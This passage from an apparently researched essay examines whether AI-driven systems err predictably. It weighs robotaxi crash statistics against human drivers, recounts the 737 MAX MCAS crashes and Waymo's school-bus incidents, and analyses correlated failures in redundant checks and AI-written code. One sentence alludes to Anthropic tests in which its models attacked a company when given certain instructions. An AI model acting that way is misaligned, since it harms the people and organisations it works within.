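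Testers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which researchers chose disturbances to make a learned agent fail, and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have revealed. This is a good way to find faults, but it does not measure how often they would occur in normal use.

### Surprises in conventional systems

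Engineers of conventional systems also run into failures that nobody foresaw. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course after 36 seconds and destroyed itself. *Disasters due to rounding error* traces the failure to the inertial reference system, which tracks the rocket's motion. After NORAD's false alarm of 1979, months of tests did not reproduce the exact failure. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and quickly affect one another. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and only confused the operators.

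These cases show that people who can read the code may still not foresee a failure, which weakens any claim that conventional software is predictable in general. But developers usually add learned components to systems that are already complex, so the errors of those components add to the conventional software faults. Williams and Yampolskiy expect more accidents as a result, because operators will understand such systems less well. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not compare accident rates with and without AI.

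In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers were surprised by a behaviour they called "bursting". An adaptive controller, which adjusts its model of a machine while running it, would work steadily for a long time, then suddenly begin to oscillate and later settle down again. During the steady period, its readings varied too little to determine the parameters of its model, so the parameters drifted. The oscillation made the readings more varied, which allowed the model to recover. Designers could not predict bursting because it happened only when the controller was running real equipment. Because the controller learned its parameters from data, bursting is an early example of why learned behaviour is hard to predict.

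Reading the instructions and repeating the arithmetic worked on the Patriot clock, but neither method has a good equivalent for a neural network. According to Stanford HAI, the cybersecurity researcher Andrew Grotto and two colleagues wanted NIST to adopt a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks extend those of older technology. That presumption is a sensible starting point for questions such as who pays after a crash, for which legal rules already exist, but the lack of equivalent methods makes it less convincing for predicting errors.

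### Predictable averages

A system's average error rate may be predictable even if nobody can tell which errors it will make. Insurers cannot predict which drivers will crash next year, but they can estimate how many will. Similarly, a detector's score on a large set of daytime images is a good guide to its score on similar images, and a few million miles of driving can give a useful estimate of a robotaxi's crash rate.

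An estimated error rate holds only while the software and the conditions stay roughly the same. It can also hide the risk of many errors at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 10,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain mistake on any given day. If the mistakes are independent, about ten cars will make it each day, and rarely more than 20. If they all depend on one rare condition that affects every car, there may be no mistakes for years and then 10,000 in a day. The average is the same in both cases, and a short test could not distinguish the second fleet from one that never makes the mistake.

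An average error rate is also more useful for some decisions than for others. A city that licenses robotaxis can compare their crash rate with human drivers', because it expects some crashes either way. For a missile-warning system, a single false alarm at the wrong moment could matter more than decades of correct readings. Officers would have to judge that alarm without knowing whether it was one of the rare errors.

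## How the errors compare with human error

Russell and Norvig do not count the misjudged lane change as a real risk of AI, because a human could make the same mistake just as easily. People do make it, but a robotaxi might make it more or less often, in different situations, or with different consequences. Most of the evidence on these points comes from self-driving cars, because their operators have to report crashes to the American regulator and the police record crashes by human drivers.

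### How often robotaxis and people crash

Waymo, which publishes the longest driving record, reports on its safety website that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on crash rates in local police records.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
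|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages, and the intervals treat the human rate as exact. Waymo includes crashes that other drivers caused. The human benchmark leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32 per cent that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

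*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier, peer-reviewed version of this comparison, covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found significantly lower rates than among human drivers for all three outcomes. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent lower, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent. None of the 11 kinds of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers. Waymo supplied the mileage and lists the paper among its safety publications, but the crash data come from federal reports that anyone can check.

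The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, did its own count in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It went through the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the numbers were small. Although IIHS decided for itself which crashes to count, it had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, and Waymo's website presents IIHS's chief research officer as a research partner.

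Part of the reduction in injuries comes from robotaxis often being empty rather than from better driving, since a human-driven car always has someone in it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty automated car. In a sample of 167 crashes, someone was hurt in 14 per cent of those with an empty automated car and 44 per cent of those with an occupied one. If the same proportions applied to Waymo's figures and every car had been carrying someone, the 82 per cent reduction would shrink to about 72 per cent. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

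The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how far people drive in that state. Its cars could therefore be much safer than the average driver but only slightly safer than a careful one.

Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars have now driven close to that distance in total, but this does not satisfy the test, because Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries and the company has changed its software along the way.

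### What raw crash counts leave out

Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record. The company reported 14 crashes between the start of its service in Austin in June 2025 and mid-January 2026. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* repeats an estimate by Electrek, a news site, that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla, the average American driver has a minor crash every 229,000 miles. On these figures, the robotaxis crash four times as often as people.

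The same arithmetic makes Waymo look bad too. Dagens gives its cars one crash every 98,000 miles, more than twice the human rate, although they have far fewer crashes that injure someone. The raw counts are misleading because companies report bumps that most drivers would never mention. Until a rule change in 2025, a self-driving car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park had to go into the federal crash data. IIHS judged that only 22 per cent of the 736 public-road crashes it examined were serious enough for a reasonable person to report. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. (This figure excludes crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.)

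A less obvious mistake is to compare crashes per mile for human drivers with crashed vehicles per mile for robotaxis. When two human drivers hit each other, the police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second figure, about one crashed vehicle every 300,000 miles, is the right one to compare with a fleet's rate. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs compares Tesla's cars with a human rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which appears to be the first figure.

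If 22 per cent of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report, that would be about three crashes, or 3.9 per million miles. IIHS's results imply about 4 per million miles for human drivers in Waymo's cities. Three crashes are too few for a firm conclusion, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from a fifth of the human rate to nearly three times it. The 22 per cent may also be too low for Tesla, because most of the reports IIHS examined came from a period when companies had to include more trivial incidents.

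During this period, a safety monitor who could intervene also sat in the front passenger seat of Tesla's cars. The crash rate therefore reflects the software and the monitor together, and the software alone might have done worse. Tesla removes crash descriptions from the public reports, so outsiders cannot sort its crashes as IIHS sorted Waymo's. The newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) claims that the robotaxis' crashes have since grown faster than their mileage, but the missing descriptions make that trend hard to interpret too.

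### The situations in which each goes wrong

A low overall crash rate may hide situations where the software does badly. Waymo's figures show a large reduction in most kinds of injury crash, with one exception.

| Injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
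| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Only one vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Rear-end collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In most of them, the other driver probably ran into the Waymo. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars from all companies struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.12, compared with 1 for human drivers.

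*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), an earlier study, gives almost the same ratio. It counted 252 cases in which a human-driven car hit a self-driving one from behind and 67 in which the reverse happened. But a person was driving the self-driving car in 72 per cent of those 67 cases. With the software driving, the self-driving car hit the other in about 19 cases and was hit in about 161, which is also a ratio of 0.12. The two studies draw on some of the same reports, so they are not fully independent.

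A self-driving car that is hit from behind may have contributed to the crash by braking hard for an obstacle that wasn't there. The crash data will still show the human-driven car as the one that struck it. Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking could distort the ratio, but found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the written crash reports. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. It tended to follow the wording of the reports, which the companies write. Jang therefore calculated the ratio from the recorded points of contact.

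Abdel-Aty and Ding matched 548 crashes of automated cars in California with human crashes at the same or similar places, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated cars as for human drivers, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 10.8. The odds that it happened during a turn were 1.99 times as high, and the odds that it happened in rain were about a third as high. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras adapt slowly to changing light, and that automated cars hesitate at turns, so other drivers run into them.

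The paper compares crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven, so it cannot show that automated cars have accidents 5.25 times more often than human drivers at dawn or dusk, as its summary claims. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 5 of them at dusk, and automated cars have 20 over the same distance, 3 of them at dusk. The odds ratio is about 3.4, even though the automated cars had fewer crashes at dusk. The high ratio in the paper also appears only after matching. In the unmatched data, which also include cars with driver-assistance systems, dawn and dusk made up 3.5 per cent of automated cars' crashes and 4.9 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

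Later evidence on turning conflicts with that finding. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This result depends partly on how the language model sorted the crashes, and Jang doesn't consider the two studies directly comparable. But Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, which suggests that turning is not a special weakness of its cars. The finding about dawn and dusk remains plausible because changing light affects cameras, but it needs to be checked against mileage.

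The general causes of human crashes are better known than the details. Abdel-Aty and Ding repeat an estimate that human error contributes to up to 90 per cent of accidents. An error can contribute to a crash without being its only cause, and software that removes one kind of error may add another. The estimate therefore does not mean that self-driving cars could prevent nine crashes in ten, although people sometimes read such figures that way. The crash in Tempe would count towards the 90 per cent because of the operator's inattention, although Uber's software also made mistakes.

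Abdel-Aty and Ding attribute 19.8 per cent of the human crashes in their data to inattention or poor driving, but only 1.8 per cent of those involving automated cars. Some of that difference is real, because phones don't distract software. However, the categories suit human drivers better than machines. An investigator can record that a driver was distracted but may have no category for tracking software that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

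### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision near elementary school*. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, described in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the girl got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but still hit her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

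Waymo says its software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026).

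The claim is plausible. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the human would only have to react about 0.3 seconds later than the software to account for the two speeds. The difference matters because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so it is more than five times as high at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

But the model presumably has the human driver approaching at the same 17 mph. If a car brakes at a constant rate $a$ over a distance $d$, its speed on impact is given by

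$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_{\text{approach}}^2 - 2ad.$$

From Waymo's figures, $2ad$ is $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, in squared miles per hour. A car that approached at $\sqrt{253}$, or about 16 mph, and braked over the same distance would have stopped just before reaching her. For the human driver in the model, $2ad$ is $17^2 - 14^2 = 93$, so that driver would have avoided her at about 10 mph. Approaching at 25 mph, the same driver would have hit her at 23 mph or more. A small difference in approach speed could therefore matter as much as the software's faster reaction.

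NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" as it approached, given that it was close to a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians nearby, according to The Pulse of NH's *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school* (2026). Other children and a crossing guard were in the area. A careful driver who saw a queue of cars outside a school might expect a child to step out from between them. Even if the software detected the girl perfectly, it may have underestimated the chance that a hidden child would appear, or set too high a threshold for slowing down. No public document shows what probability, if any, it assigned to a hidden child appearing.

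KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Riggs, who directs a University of San Francisco initiative on autonomous vehicles. He says that Waymo's cars, unlike many human drivers, keep to the speed limit in school zones, and that a faster car would have caused a much more serious collision. NHTSA's investigation covers whether the car kept to the limit that morning. The NTSB says that all aspects of the crash remain under investigation, and it has not yet named a probable cause.

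Some self-driving cars may also exceed the speed limit. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, speed in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

### The same mistake in thousands of cars

If 17 mph was too fast outside that school, other Waymo cars with the same software would probably have made the same mistake. Human drivers would have driven at different speeds, and some would have slowed down enough.

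A shared fault is easier to find, however. Between the end of January 2025 and the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars averaged about 417,000 miles a day without a human driver. If the software makes a certain mistake once in a million miles, the fleet will make it every two or three days. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would, at the same rate, make it about once in 83 years. If Waymo takes two months to find and repair the fault, its cars will make the mistake about 25 times, then stop if the repair works. Human drivers with the same error rate would make as many mistakes over the same distance, but correcting one driver would not correct the others.

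The repair may not work, though. By late January 2026, the Austin school district had recorded 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Waymo had recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December to correct the fault, but Austin's district said the violations continued after the software update.

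On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo says it finished updating the affected cars. The update therefore probably didn't remove the fault completely. It may still have made incidents less frequent, since the period after it may have been longer than the period before, and the fleet was growing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and NHTSA has not reached a finding.

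People pass stopped school buses too. In Austin on 12 January 2026, six vehicles passed the same bus while it was picking up children. One was a Waymo that stopped, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. The other five probably had human drivers. They may have passed the bus for different reasons, such as impatience or not noticing its stop arms, in which case no single correction would have stopped all five.

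A fleet can also cause trouble even when each car follows a reasonable rule. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights. According to Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, Waymo's software treated the junctions as four-way stops, the standard procedure. But groups of its cars stood still at intersections and blocked streets, and the company had to suspend its service. One driver who hesitates at a dark traffic light causes a short delay, but dozens of cars that hesitate for the same reason can block the roads that emergency vehicles need.

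### How far the comparison with people holds

A human driver could have hit the girl in Santa Monica or passed the bus in Austin, so Russell and Norvig are right that people can make such mistakes too. But the evidence does not support, as a general rule, their claim that people make them "just as easily". In their own example, a car changes lanes into another vehicle. Waymo's cars had 12 injury crashes between vehicles side by side, compared with 68 expected from human drivers, and the other driver was probably at fault in some of the 12. Jang found that in crashes of this kind, the driverless car was stationary 65 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven cars. People therefore seem to make this mistake more often than Waymo's software does. Avride's cars have made it too, but there is no comparable mileage figure to show whether they make it more often than people.

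Some mistakes are possible for a person but very unlikely for one who is paying attention. The Los Angeles Times describes a Waymo that ran over a cat in San Francisco. The cat had been under the stationary car for several seconds, and a woman was crouching beside the car to coax the cat out. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. An attentive person would also not repeatedly lose track of which way a pedestrian had been walking, as Uber's software in effect did in Tempe.

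Other road users get little warning of such mistakes. Drivers leave more room around a car that is weaving, but a robotaxi may drive perfectly for a year and then misread a row of cones. The mistakes could still be rare enough that the car is safer overall than a human driver, as Waymo's injury figures suggest.

In missile warning, Petrov correctly judged that his computer's alert was false. In air defence, the crew of the Vincennes made a mistake even though their computers were largely right. There are far too few such cases to compare human and computer error rates.

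For software agents, the comparison lacks a human baseline. A person moving Gupta's files might also have failed to check that the folder existed. Anthropic did not say how often human testers would have attacked a real company if given the same instructions as its models.

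## Checks that stop one wrong estimate from causing harm

Russell and Norvig recommend building systems with checks and balances, so that one wrong estimate does not lead directly to an action. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service without enough of these checks. Its flight software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and two of the aircraft crashed shortly after take-off. The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 killed all 189 people on board, according to Bellamy (2019). Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

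### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The software, called MCAS, responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS was meant to keep a pilot from stalling the plane. It lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that the safety analysis had rated MCAS as non-hazardous, which allowed designers to use a single sensor. On the Lion Air aircraft, someone had miscalibrated a replacement sensor during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed. MCAS therefore responded to a stall that was not about to happen.

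America's aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes how the error grew. The pilots could counter MCAS with a switch, but releasing the switch reset the software, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, so after several pushes it had moved too far for the pilots to compensate with the elevators, the movable panels at the tail.

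Boeing had counted on the pilots to correct a malfunction. It followed official guidance in assuming they would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing at first defended the design by saying that pilots could have disabled MCAS with an established procedure. But the faulty sensor that set off MCAS also produced several other confusing effects in the cockpit, which made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong.

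An alert warning that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure until Boeing could change the design, and the second crash happened four months after that order.

Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and limited it to one push each time the angle becomes too large. It also capped how far MCAS can move the stabiliser in total, so that the pilots keep enough control with the elevators. A separate monitor now stops wrong stabiliser commands from the flight computers, and every aircraft has the alert for sensor disagreement. The FAA describes the result as "increased checks and balances at the system level". The FAA also required that safety after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on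 how fast the pilots react.

### Comparing sensors and taking a vote

When two sensors of the same type disagree, the software can detect a fault but cannot tell from the disagreement which sensor is wrong. This hardly matters for MCAS, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it and the software does not have to move the nose. But a self-driving car still has to decide whether to brake when two sensors disagree about an obstacle.

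With three sensors, the software can use the reading that at least two of them agree on. Suppose each sensor misses 1 per cent of obstacles, gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of clear roads, and makes its errors independently of the others.

| When the car brakes | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors reports one | 0.01% | 1.99% |
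| Both of two sensors report one | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors report one | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, the designer can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote reduces both, but it costs more, and the sensors' errors still have to be independent. Three identical cameras facing a low sun may all miss the same cyclist, and the majority vote will then wrongly indicate that the road is clear.

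Sensors that measure different physical effects are less likely to fail together, which is why missile-warning officers compare satellite data with radar data. In a car, lidar still works in the dark, when a camera is less reliable. However, using different types of sensors does not protect against mistakes in the software that combines their readings or forecasts what happens next.

### Checks that fail together

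If two checks each fail once in a thousand cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose a fraction $\beta$ of each check's failures comes from a cause that disables both. If $p$ is the failure rate of one check, the chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \bigl[(1-\beta)p\bigr]^2.$$

If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the probability of a joint failure from that cause is $0.1 \times 0.001$, or one in 10,000. Independent failures coinciding add less than one in a million.

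| Share of failures with a common cause | Two checks all fail | Three checks all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A third check helps a great deal if the checks fail independently, but adds almost nothing if even 1 per cent of the failures have a cause common to all three. Engineers would then gain more by finding and removing the common cause, which might be a shared power supply, a shared computer or, for learned systems, the same training data.

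In 1986, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities worked separately to write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

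Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had tested heavily. Six of the 27 student programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

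The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine, which failed 936 times, failed in every one of those 323 cases. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together, because the expected overlap was only about 0.3 cases per million.

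The students had made similar mistakes about geometry. For example, four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They do not blame the specification, which had been used by an earlier team and corrected.

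The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. They conclude only that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI coding agents. Given the same specification, the agents produced 48 programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times in a million, compared with 115 expected. The agents used different models and wrote in three programming languages, but many made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

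Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote across every possible group of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of that 387, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. Voting did little to prevent failures when programs made the same mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

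Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain. A developer who asks a second copy of a model to check an agent's work can therefore expect much less protection than a different model would give, and even a different model will share some of the mistakes.

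Developers cannot easily show by testing that two very reliable checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. About 3,000 cases without a failure are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that one check fails no more than once in a thousand cases. Showing with the same confidence that two checks fail together no more than once in a million takes about three million cases without a joint failure.

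### Physical limits and integrity alarms

A monitor can check whether an estimate is physically possible. For example, if a tracker mixes up two cars and reports impossible sideways speeds, the monitor can reject those speeds without identifying the cause. But it will accept an estimate that places a car 5 metres from its true position, because a car could well be there.

Engineers can also limit what a system does with an estimate, as Boeing did when it capped how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Such a limit works even if nobody foresaw the cause of the wrong estimate, but it may also restrict a correct action. In Tempe, Uber's limits on braking kept the car from braking as hard as it could once the software finally recognised the danger.

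Measurement gating discards a single reading that looks wrong, while an integrity alarm marks the whole estimate as unusable. Layh and Gebre-Egziabher (2015) explain in *Innovation*, an article on navigation for small drones, that such alarms compare sensor readings with the position the filter predicts. A sudden jump sets off the alarm quickly, but a fault that grows slowly may corrupt the estimate before the alarm goes off.

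In a simple filter, a slow fault may never set off the alarm. Suppose the gain is a constant $K$, the filter otherwise predicts movement correctly, and a faulty sensor drifts by $r$ with each reading. The estimate follows the sensor, and the difference between reading and prediction settles at

$$\frac{r}{K}.$$

If the sensor drifts by 1 centimetre per reading and the gain is 0.2, the difference between the reading and the estimate never exceeds 5 centimetres. At ten readings a second, the estimated position is wrong by almost 6 metres after a minute, yet an alarm set for a difference of 10 centimetres does not go off. A second position sensor without the fault would reveal the drift within a few seconds.

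Layh and Gebre-Egziabher divide a drone's sensors among several filters and blend the results. If a filter detects a fault, it raises its uncertainty estimate and the blend gives it less weight. They tested this on recorded flights with satellite positioning removed for three minutes. Without the satellite data, one filter's position estimate drifted badly, and the blend switched to another filter that used airspeed. When the satellite data returned, the blend went back to its original weights.

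The method relies on a faulty filter reporting high uncertainty. A filter that is wrong but reports little uncertainty keeps most of its influence on the blended estimate. The filters also share some sensors, so their errors are correlated, and the blend has to account for that. An alarm set to respond faster will catch more faults but also reject more good estimates.

### Where to operate and what to fall back on

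A company can keep an agent out of situations it handles badly, as Waymo did by using weather controls to keep its cars away from roads likely to flood. Such limits are useful before anyone has found the cause of a fault, but someone has to recognise the dangerous situation in advance.

When a check finds a problem, the agent needs a safe action to take. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway control system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps (movable parts of the wing), and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed for long enough. The crew could then continue and land using backup procedures.

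Stopping is usually safe for a train, but a self-driving car that stops in a junction can block an ambulance. A fallback also does nothing if the checks miss the problem. If both railway programs wrongly classify a track as clear, their outputs match and the signal stays green.

ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. These hazards can come from situations the sensors or software cannot handle, or from foreseeable misuse. Developers who follow the standard identify the conditions that could trigger such hazards and assess the risk. If the risk is unreasonable, they improve the system or restrict its use. They then test the system in known dangerous situations, look for unknown ones, and keep monitoring the vehicles after release.

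The standard does not tell developers which sensors to use, and it leaves them to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. Its distinction between known and unknown dangers helps in judging Waymo's trouble with school buses. That danger may have been unknown when Waymo released the software, but it was well known by the time one of its cars stopped for a bus in Austin in January 2026.

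### The school bus in Austin

In October 2025, the American regulator NHTSA began investigating after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta passed a stopped school bus that had its stop arm extended and was letting children off. In its opening document, NHTSA judged that there had probably been other cases, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Waymo's recall report, which NHTSA published that December, explains one cause. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses. On 20 August it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With this software, a car could stop for a school bus, wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

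This factual error caused the wrong action only because the software prioritized keeping out of the way over staying put. After Waymo changed that priority, the software could still misjudge whether it was blocking the bus, but that mistake should no longer have made the car leave.

Waymo found the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed the fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked the fault to 12 police citations but no collisions.

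Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, when children were travelling, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district had counted 19 incidents, including one where a pupil had just passed in front of a Waymo car and was still crossing the road. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused, and that it could also have put safety drivers in its cars.

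Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. But by 5 December the district had reported a twentieth violation, which happened after Waymo said it had fixed the fault, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The school district had asked Waymo to avoid these hours. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles then passed the bus from behind.

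The Waymo sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, including the Waymo. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

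Waymo's 2025 remedy would probably not have prevented this. It required the software to stay put for a bus with active signals. That rule was sound, but it depended on knowing whether the signals were active, and here the software received a wrong answer about that.

A human answer is evidence, and like a sensor reading it can be wrong. Suppose the software gives a 90 per cent chance that the signals are active, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives

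$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32.$$

If passing an active bus is 20 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the threshold for waiting is again a 4.8 per cent chance that the bus is active, so the car should clearly stay where it is. A single "No" from the worker would be enough to justify passing only if the worker were wrong less than about once in 180 answers.

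A second worker who also answered "No" would lower the probability to about 2.4 per cent, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. If both saw the same unclear picture from the car's camera, the second answer would add little. Waymo could also have the car accept a "Yes" at once, because the worst result is a short delay, but require more evidence after a "No".

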